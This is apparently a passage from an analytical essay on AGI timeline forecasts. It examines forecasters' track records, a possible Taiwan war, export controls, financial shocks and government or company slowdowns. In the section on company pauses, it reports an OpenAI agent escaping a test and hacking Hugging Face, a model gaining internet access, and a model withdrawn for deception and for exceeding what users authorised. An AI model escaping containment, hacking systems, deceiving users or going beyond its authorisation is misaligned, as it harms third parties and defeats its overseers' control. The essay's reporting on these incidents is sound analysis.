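Critics have also overreacted. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, so he was giving AGI nearly even odds of arriving this decade. Five months later, he had moved his coding date up by about 18 months. Marcus also wrote that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, a claim that can be checked when the term ends in January 2029.

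The defence of these revisions is that forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something, and these two have revised theirs in both directions and published their reasons. Mowshowitz thinks much of the November change was overdue.

A mathematical test can help detect overreaction to new evidence. Someone who weighs evidence properly can make a few big changes to a probability or many small ones, but not many big ones. If she starts at 50%, the squares of all her changes until the answer is known should add up to 0.25 on average. A single jump from 50% to certainty gives that total (0.5²). Moving from 50% to 20%, then 60%, 30% and 70% gives 0.5, twice the average, before the answer is even known. The AI Futures Project publishes full distributions, so anyone could run this test on its probability of SAR before 2029, for example.

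The medians alone are not enough for the test, but the reasons for each change differ in quality. The delay in 2025 came mostly from fixing a faulty model, so it was not good evidence that AI progress had slowed. The changes in April and August were based on several kinds of data. The November change was in the right direction, since METR's result was far outside the August model's predictions. The size of that change is harder to justify because it depends heavily on one redacted report.

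### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set a test for this prediction. He would count it as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not automate AI research, most other research that people can do remotely, or the vast majority of remote office jobs. In autumn 2025 he gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true, and he assumed that Anthropic's own estimate was about 50%.

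On those figures, the arrival of powerful AI on time would be strong evidence for Anthropic's judgement relative to Greenblatt's, while one miss would be only weak evidence against it. Anthropic gave arrival on time about eight times the probability that Greenblatt did (50% against 6%), but he gave a miss less than twice the probability that Anthropic did (94% against 50%).

Anthropic published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what its forecast date implied. By September 2026, research engineers would work about five times as fast as without AI, and AI would succeed at most engineering tasks that take people many months. By December, AI would do virtually all research engineering. The predicted speedup may have happened, if the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report is really about fivefold. AI is far behind on task length, since OpenAI's agents still couldn't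 finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves in October. Anthropic's forecast can now come true only if progress is extremely fast over the next few months.

A related claim by Dario Amodei shows why the choice of measure matters. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Greenblatt thinks this didn't happen on time, but doubts that reaching 90% would have meant much. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster when it was probably already writing most of their code.

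Todd's rule of thumb suggests that AGI could still arrive this decade even if Anthropic is wrong about early 2027. If developments take one to three times as long as leaders forecast, what Anthropic predicted in March 2025, 22 months ahead, would happen between early 2027 and autumn 2030. Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts, though, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

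### From benchmark scores to AGI

Greenblatt forecast benchmark results well but underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In autumn 2025 he calculated that, on METR's trend, models would reach a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. They had reached both by September 2026. But METR found that AI was speeding up AI progress considerably more than he had expected, and this matters more for the date of AGI than the benchmark results do.

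In larger groups, too, short-term accuracy has had little connection to long-term views. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 outcomes about as well as those who expected them later. This makes sense, because two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how relevant those scores are to ordinary work. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction by 2100.

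It is also unclear how to correct a forecast of AGI for past errors. In spring 2026, the panel's experts put AGI about 24 years away. Epoch's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, and if the panel is as accurate, AGI will arrive in about 2050. Todd's forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030 nearly came true in about a fifth of the time he had allowed. If the panel's forecast is wrong by the same proportion, AGI will arrive in about 2031. The researchers' forecast for a great mathematical problem came true in about a seventeenth of the time they had allowed, and the same proportional error in the panel's forecast would mean AGI in late 2027. The recent record is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but it is almost no help in estimating how much earlier.

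Eighteen months is also a short and unusual period. Reasoning models and the rapid growth of reinforcement learning raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and revenue then rose. A forecaster could therefore get a dozen questions right or wrong depending on whether they happened to expect that one development. Forecasts have also erred in the opposite direction before, since the founders' predictions were decades too early. Nobody can yet tell whether company leaders have better judgement than superforecasters or were simply optimistic during a very good period for AI.

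### What makes a forecast scorable

Anyone can score a forecast that names an observable result, a date, a probability and a judge. Simon's chess prediction named a result and a date. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take five to 500 years, so no one can show before 2477 that he expected them too soon.

One question in the 2022 tournament, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, meets all these conditions. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower scores are better. If Bostrom affirms it, the experts' 9% scores 0.83 and the superforecasters' 1% scores 0.98. If he doesn't, the scores are 0.008 and 0.0001. Both groups would do badly in the first case and well in the second,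 so even a perfectly clear question may do little to show which group forecasts better.

The most useful questions can be settled well before 2030 and get different answers from people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late. METR's 80% time horizon is a good candidate because, if the recent trend continues, it would reach eight hours by July 2027, years before the panel's experts expect.

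## Wars, blockades and trade controls that could change the supply of computing power

All the forecasts with known outcomes come from years when the supply of AI chips kept growing, and most forecasters with short timelines assume this will continue. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, criticises AI forecasters for rarely saying how likely they think a war over Taiwan is or how it would change their predicted dates. A war or trade dispute could slow AI by cutting off new chips, raising electricity prices, damaging data centres, frightening investors or scattering chip engineers, and the loss of Taiwan's chip factories would do the most damage.

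### Dependence on Taiwan

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026). TSMC's plants there do nearly all the leading-edge manufacturing and nearly all the packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Memory production is less concentrated in Taiwan because two of the three main memory makers are South Korean.

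An analyst quoted by Fortune (2023) expected TSMC's factory in Arizona to provide only a small, single-digit percentage of the company's capacity. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that efforts to build enough advanced capacity outside Taiwan "remain in early stages", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. If Taiwan stopped production and factories elsewhere kept making a tenth as many AI chips as the world makes now, installed computing power would grow by about 7% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025.

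80,000 Hours thinks an invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. A blockade might leave them intact but unable to operate, because they need imported materials and foreign maintenance, and Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas that arrives by ship. The factories could restart after a short blockade, so it would delay chip production by months, whereas an invasion could stop production for years.

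Estimates of the time needed to replace TSMC vary widely. 80,000 Hours thinks new American factories could restore supply within a couple of years. The forum post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The shorter estimates look optimistic. Companies that matched TSMC's technology would still have to match its output, and they would have to wait for ASML's lithography machines, which are scarce even in peacetime. Much of TSMC's advantage also comes from the knowledge of its engineers, who might not escape a war or agree to work for an occupier.

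The gap between 20 months and 15 years matters less than it seems for a forecast that ends in 2030. If war broke out in mid-2028, even a 20-month recovery would leave less than a year of normal supply before the end of 2030.

### How likely a war is

The table gives the most recent forecasts available. The Metaculus figures come from *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) and related questions, as they stood in November 2025. The others come from Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, where people bet with play money, and from the betting exchange Polymarket, whose price appears in Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*

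| Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | End of 2027 | 13% | Polymarket, July 2026 |
| Full-scale invasion | 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 32% | Manifold, May 2026 |
| Full-scale blockade | 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 13% | Metaculus, November 2025 |

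These probabilities are rough estimates. In early 2025, Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%, while a panel of forecasters quoted on the Manifold page put it at 43%, with individual answers from 20% to 70%. None of the questions directly covers the chance of a long interruption in chip supply before the end of 2030, which is what an AI forecaster needs to know. An invasion could destroy the factories without giving China control of the island, and a blockade might last only a few weeks.

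Sources agree more about when China might invade Taiwan. American officials increasingly doubt that it will do so before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption campaign has set back China's armed forces, and Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. The officials expect the danger to rise if the ruling party wins again. Amanda Hsiao, an analyst quoted in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, thinks China's purge of its top commanders has ruled out an invasion until at least March 2028.

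### How far progress would slow

If chip production halted, companies could still train and run models on the chips already in data centres, and researchers could still improve algorithms. But AI progress has depended on the stock of chips growing severalfold each year. If the stock would otherwise have tripled each year, a two-year halt would leave it at a ninth of the size it would have reached.

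Algorithms would also improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which only experiments limit algorithmic progress. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power eventually halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down around 2028 even without a war, the model forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

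To check part of the model, they compared larger and smaller versions of two families of AI models, each trained with the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between computing power and ability, but it doesn't test the more doubtful assumption that extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing without extra experiments. If that assumption is wrong, the model overstates the delay. However, AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage would limit their numbers too.

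The model's equations also give a rough estimate of the effect of a complete halt in the supply of new chips. This estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency and the computing power for experiments had both been tripling every year, and that doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of progress. With the number of experiments frozen, efficiency would improve 3.2-fold in two years instead of ninefold. The effective compute of a company with no new chips would therefore grow 3.2-fold in two years instead of the usual 144-fold, an increase that would normally take less than six months.

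A leading company could shorten its delay by taking over chips from services that matter less to a government at war. If it doubled its share as soon as the halt began, it would make nearly a year of normal progress in two years, and the delay would be about 12 months instead of 18. These calculations leave out any growth in AI's own contribution to research, which could shorten the delay further.

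### Adding a shock to a forecast

Forecasters can weigh a shock in the same way as an agreed pause. If p is the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 without it, r the chance with it and q the chance that it happens, the overall forecast is

(1 − q) × p + q × r

With q = 10%, p = 50% and r = 25%, the total is 45% + 2.5%, or 47.5%. The shock halves the chance of AGI if it happens, but it lowers the total by only 2.5 points because it probably won't happen. Using Manifold's 32% for q lowers the total to 42%. With p at 50%, the shock can't lower the total by more than half of q, even if it makes AGI by 2030 impossible.

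This correction applies only to forecasts that assume no war. Traders on Kalshi and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were asked what will happen, so their forecasts should already account for the possibility of war. Subtracting a few percentage points for a war over Taiwan would count that risk twice.

The value of r depends heavily on when the shock comes. In the table, two forecasters give AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030. One spreads that chance evenly, at 16% a year, while the other puts more of it early, with 30% for 2027 and 11% for each later year. Both think a war would cut the yearly chance to 6% for the rest of the decade.

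| War begins at the start of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030, even spread | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030, early spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 30% | 42% |
| 2029 | 38% | 45% |
| 2030 | 44% | 47% |

If American officials are right that China is unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, the risk of an invasion matters little to forecasts of AGI in 2027 and far more to forecasts of AGI in 2030 or later.

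A later war would also leave more chips running. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year from the equivalent of 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, halting chip production in January 2027 would freeze it at 50 million, while halting production in January 2029 would freeze it at about 310 million. The largest training run that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030 needs the equivalent of about 25 million H100s for nine months, which is half of the 2027 stock but only 8% of the 2029 stock. But OpenAI and Anthropic may already be using most of the world's AI compute by 2029, which would leave them few chips to take over from others.

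The formula is slightly wrong if AI progress makes war more likely. Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, argued in October that China might move against Taiwan to block American progress if it thought the United States was too far ahead in AI (Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机*). War would then be more likely when AGI was close. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, or a slow one, with a 20% chance. If the chance of war is 15% on the fast path and 5% on the slow one, and war halves the chance of AGI on either, the overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 46.8%. It would be 47.5% if the chance of war were 10% on both paths, so the connection barely changes the forecast.

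War could also raise r. 80,000 Hours expects that a war with China might bring massive investment in AI as governments looked for an advantage. The money couldn't buy more chips than were being made, so at first it would mostly move existing chips from other uses to AI research.

### Export controls on chips and chip-making tools

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. These controls hold back Chinese developers, but they change the date of the world's first AGI only if a Chinese company would otherwise have built it first, or if they affect how fast the leading American companies progress.

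The effect on China could be large. If the controls leave a Chinese developer with a tenth of its American rival's computing power, it would be 11 months behind, assuming the two have equally good algorithms and their effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Controls on chip-making tools work more slowly, by limiting how fast China can expand its own production. If the Chinese developer's computing power only doubles each year while its rival's quadruples, the tenfold shortfall becomes 40-fold after two years.

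Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, but only if rivals don't have the same algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention in January 2025 for models that were cheap to train. According to 80,000 Hours, its V3 model was about ten times as efficient as GPT-4, which had come out two years earlier, and this gain was roughly in line with the general trend. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that Chinese researchers had caught up on methods, but it does little to show that a shortage of chips had made them unusually inventive.

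The export controls may even help American companies a little. TSMC can't always meet demand, according to Anthropic's filing, so chips that China isn't allowed to buy go to other customers. If Chinese companies would have bought 15% of the world's supply, everyone else gets about 18% more. When the stock is tripling every year, this one-time gain equals less than two months of growth. The controls are therefore little reason to change the date in a forecast that an American company will build the first AGI.

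Critics argue that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. Events in 2025 gave this argument some support, as the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China and then relented, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The argument is stronger for the 2030s than for this decade, because faster growth would take years to make up for the initial loss. If controls cut the computing power available to Chinese companies to a tenth but raised its yearly growth from twofold to threefold, China would need 5.7 years to catch up with where it would have been without them (log 10 / log 1.5).

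A stronger Chinese chip industry would also reduce how much computing power China would lose in a war over Taiwan. China now depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power, and in a war it would lose American chips as well. For this reason, according to the forum post, the United States might keep much of its lead. China could also use a blockade to win concessions without a war. The post suggests that Washington might loosen export controls, or even offer access to the technology of TSMC or ASML, as part of a settlement.

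### Critical minerals

China can retaliate by restricting the raw materials and parts it supplies. Lawfare describes China's recent moves against sensitive American supply chains as a response to widening US technology restrictions, and expects Beijing to look for ways to slow American AI if it decides that a breakthrough is near. In October 2025 China announced broad licence requirements for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chip-making equipment. It suspended them for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea at the end of that month. The announcement showed that China was willing to restrict these exports, but the suspension came too soon to show how much the rules would harm chip production.

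The closest recent test came in early 2026, when the war between Iran and the United States and Israel blocked helium exports from the Persian Gulf. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers. Epoch AI didn't expect the disruption to stop AI chip production, because chipmakers could outbid most other users. South Korea had enough helium in reserve to last until June, and its memory makers were arranging supplies from the United States.

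Chipmakers could probably pay far more for scarce minerals too, since a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars contains only tiny amounts of them. But if a government refuses licences to particular buyers, offering more money won't change its decision the way it could change a helium dealer's. Those buyers would have to rely on stockpiles, resale through other countries, or new mines and refineries, which take years to build. A long, well-enforced embargo would therefore probably have a larger effect than an accident that removes the same amount of material from the market.

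### The Iran war as a test of energy and data centres

The same war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping from the end of February and cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply. Gas prices rose by roughly 70% in Europe and Asia. Yet TSMC's electricity cost only about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, and Epoch AI calculates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories. A shortage would be worse than high prices, but Epoch AI expects Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other factories before chip factories.

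Existing data centres would probably keep running, but a 10–20% increase in total costs could make some planned ones in Europe and Asia unprofitable. Gas prices hardly moved in the United States, where most AI data centres are, because the country produces more gas than it uses and can't export much more than it already does. Developers could build more of their new sites there.

The big technology companies were still rapidly increasing their investment in the third quarter of 2026, which fits Epoch AI's view that the war wouldn't derail the expansion. This doesn't show that energy shocks are harmless, because the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April, and investment might have grown even faster without the war.

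Iran also directly attacked Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf, interrupting some of Amazon's services. These data centres were not built for AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI with a planned capacity of over a gigawatt. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. If an attack destroyed a tenth of all AI computing power while the total was tripling each year, the industry would make up the loss in about five weeks.

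A single company could suffer much more, and might fall months behind if it lost a site as large as Colossus 2 during a training run. A war between the United States and China would put far more computing power at risk than the war in Iran did. The forum post describes possible attacks on chip factories and data centres in both countries, and suggests that enough mutual sabotage could delay AGI significantly.

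### A financial crisis

The Gulf matters to AI mainly as a source of money. Its AI investments have reportedly reached $300 billion in total, according to Epoch AI, but it invests only tens of billions a year, while global spending on AI infrastructure may soon pass $1 trillion a year. A general financial crisis would affect many more of the lenders that the expansion now depends on than a crisis limited to the Gulf would.

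AI can fall well behind trend even if spending continues. The next table assumes that the stock of AI chips has been tripling every year, that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, and that the stock starts tripling again after two years of slower growth.

| During the two years | Stock after two years, compared with the start | Shortfall from trend | Delay in the growth of computing power |
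|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 9 times | None | None |
| Spending stays flat | 3.5 times | 2.6-fold | 10 months |
| Spending halves | 2.2 times | 4-fold | 15 months |
| No new chips | No change | 9-fold | 24 months |

A crisis that stopped spending from growing would cause a delay nearly half as long as a complete halt in chip production would. It should be easier to recover from, because the factories and their engineers would still be there. If a forecaster gave such a crisis a 20% chance and thought it would lower the probability of AGI by 2030 from 50% to 40%, the risk of it would take two percentage points off the overall forecast, almost as much as in the Taiwan example.

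A fall in share prices alone may do little to slow the growth of computing power. DeepSeek's models set off a crash in Western AI shares in January 2025, but the world's total AI computing power still tripled that year. To slow that growth, a crisis would have to make lenders refuse new loans or customers spend less on AI. Customers have little reason to spend less if AI is cheaper than the staff it replaces, and a recession might lead some firms to use more of it.

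The risks of a conflict over Taiwan and a financial crisis also overlap. A witness at a 2025 hearing warned that a Chinese takeover of the island would spark a "global depression" by cutting off the supply of chips, Defense One (2025) reported. A forecaster who subtracts 2.5 points for Taiwan and two for a financial crisis therefore counts part of the same disaster twice. It is better to estimate the chance of AGI separately in cases that can't overlap, such as a war with a depression, a war without one, a depression without a war, and neither.

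## State rivalry and agreed slowdowns

Governments can deliberately change the pace of AI development, while a war or a depression would slow it as a side effect. Rivalry with China gives American leaders a reason to hurry, while fear of losing control of AI has led the heads of several leading companies to ask for a slowdown. Despite many announcements, governments have so far imposed very few requirements.

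### What a national project could add

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. The government has not taken over AI companies' work or merged the companies.

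The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American output in their most expensive years. The same share today would be roughly $130 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, which is over 2% of American output, although some of it goes abroad or to things other than AI. A new Apollo programme would add about 18% to these four companies' planned spending. When computing power triples every year, an extra 18% equals less than two months of growth.

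Even that assumes the government could find chips to buy. TSMC can't always meet demand, so a new public buyer would mostly outbid private ones. In an emergency a state could spend far more than 0.4% of output, as the United States did in the Second World War, but it couldn't build a chip factory in a few months, however much it spent.

A state has powers that companies lack. It can approve power plants quickly, waive planning rules, and order manufacturers to fill AI orders first. These powers matter most where permits and queues hold companies back, as they may with electricity.

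A government could also combine the AI companies' work into a single project. If three developers of equal size merged, they would have three times as many chips as each had alone. At the usual twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, that equals about five months of growth (log 3 / log 12). If a forecaster gives AGI a steady 16% chance each year, and so a 50% chance by the end of 2030, gaining those five months would raise the 50% to 54%. The project would also combine the companies' unpublished methods and stop them from repeating one another's experiments.

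A merger could easily waste those five months. Staff would need security clearances, which many foreign researchers might not get, and a single organisation may overlook an idea that one of three rivals would have tried. The Manhattan Project took just under three years from General Leslie Groves's appointment to the first test, so an AI project that started in 2028 would have to match that pace to finish by the end of 2030.

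Security may be the better argument for a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Stopping theft would preserve the American lead over China but do little to make the first AGI arrive sooner.

### Secrecy, separate chip industries and sabotage

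Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, estimate that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. They think much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Tighter secrecy would therefore slow China more than the United States, though it would also slow American companies somewhat, because they learn from one another's publications and from staff who change jobs.

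The two countries' chip industries are separating as well. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it builds up its own suppliers. Duplicating an industry is expensive, but most of the delay falls on China, which is already behind.

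Sabotage could also delay the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI could disrupt the rival's training with cyberattacks or, if those failed, attack its data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would make an open bid for dominance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommends that the United States prepare for such a policy by gathering more intelligence on foreign AI projects and developing cyber weapons that could deter them.

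The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in two ways. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI project succeeds. A nuclear attack is also hard to mistake for anything else, while no visible event shows that an AI project is about to succeed. If AI research speeds up sharply, the time between the first clear warning and success could be a few months.

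The damage is also temporary. If a developer's computing power normally quadrupled each year, it would recover from losing half its chips in six months, so a saboteur would have to keep attacking and risk a war each time. Even without an attack, the threat could cause some delay, because a developer that took it seriously would spread its chips over more sites and spend time and money guarding them. But it might instead hide the project and work faster.

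### Company pauses

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported in August. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller ones. In September, a research model got limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October.

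The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and much of the company's training continued during the first. On 12 September, between the two pauses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call. Amodei and more than 1,000 other employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

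Amodei's plan, which would not stop training, has three parts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, the US government would exempt companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that the global talks might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic can act alone only on evaluator access, which it has begun to provide.

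Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities. For the forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, a one-year delay lowers that chance to 41%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 29%. But METR found in the same weeks that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At half that pace, the company would still be moving as fast as it did in most of 2025.

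A pause by one company also delays the first AGI by no more than that company's lead. If the leading developer is three months ahead and stops for six, the second passes it after three months, and the first AGI comes three months late. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superhuman AI.

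Companies may withhold a product without slowing their research. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI planned to train later models from the same base, so the cancellation may not have delayed them much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow releases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might make it easier for them to slow down together.

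### What governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed in May to hold talks on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts both governments published after a summit in Washington in September. The two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a meeting due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither text limits what anyone may build. Where the Chinese text says "AI", the American text says "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for it.

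Trump said immediately afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. If he is right about the lead, China would need more time to catch up, so the United States could pause for longer than Lifland and colleagues suppose.

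The November meeting in Shenzhen produced an understanding that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentioned it. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so it wouldn't delay AGI even if both armies followed it.

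In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and certain systems that might lead to it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and Trump, who could veto it, has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

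| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Direct effect on the date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses of August and September | Over | A few weeks at most |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | In force, voluntary | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in writing | None |
| Human role in military decisions | Announced by Bessent, not in writing | None |
| Antitrust exemption and "speed limit" | Proposed by Amodei | Depends on the terms |
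| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not law | Large, if other countries did the same |
| Limits on research compute | Proposed by Lifland and colleagues | From months to many years |

### How a limit on computing power changes the date

Lifland and colleagues published four options for American regulation in August. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their chips to serve customers. Under the second option, companies would have to use at least 70% of their chips for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of the chips would, so the equivalent of 10% would still go toward capabilities.

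The delay depends on whether the rule caps training and experiments at a share of a company's chips or at a fixed amount of computing. Suppose a company now uses half its chips for training and experiments, and the rule cuts this to a tenth. The table shows how long its effective compute would then take to grow 12-fold, normally a year's progress, and 144-fold. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a halt in chip production.

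| Limit | Time for a 12-fold increase | Time for a 144-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 2 years |
| Training and experiments get a fifth of their usual share | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| Largest training run stays at today's size, experiments grow as usual | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Training and experiments both stay at today's size | 10 years | 130 years |

Lowering the limit on the share of a company's chips from half to a tenth delays every milestone by a little over a year. The company's total quadruples every year, so within 14 months a tenth of its chips does as much work as half did before. With a limit on the amount of compute, the delay is longer for later milestones, as it is for a compute slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

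The 130-year figure is not a literal forecast, because the calculation leaves out AI's own help with research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and if that feedback loop can sustain itself without new chips, even a complete freeze on the amount of research computing would not stop progress. A freeze should therefore work better before AI has automated research than after. Lifland and colleagues are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile from about the arrival of an Automated Coder, but they disagree about whether to start now.

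Their third option would weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. METR estimates that in October, AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If models from nine months before would have given a factor of 1.2, the rule would cut the company's overall pace from twice the old rate to about 1.4 times. The rule would have a larger effect if AI research took off, because models nine months apart would then differ much more in ability. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to object, since on their view the rule would barely slow companies down.

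The fourth option would limit risk instead of speed. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. The group itself calls this limit enormously high, since American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies stayed at the limit, their combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. The rule would delay AGI only while companies couldn't persuade the assessors that going faster was safe. It also requires assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and a government that doesn't use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes.

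The group expects that the United States, acting alone, could hold back for at most a year or so before China caught up. An international agreement could last for years or decades. If one took effect in January 2028 and cut the yearly chance of AGI from 16% to 2%, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be 21% instead of 50%. A forecaster who gives such an agreement a 10% chance should subtract about three percentage points from the overall figure, and one who gives a one-year American pause a 20% chance should subtract about two.

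### Hidden chips and chips saved up

An international limit would have to cover nearly every advanced chip. A state that hid 1% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents expected in January 2027 could carry out a nine-month training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, eight times as many as Grok 4's training took. The electricity needed would make a single site hard to hide, but a government could divide the chips among several sites. Lifland and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips now, before an agreement depends on it.

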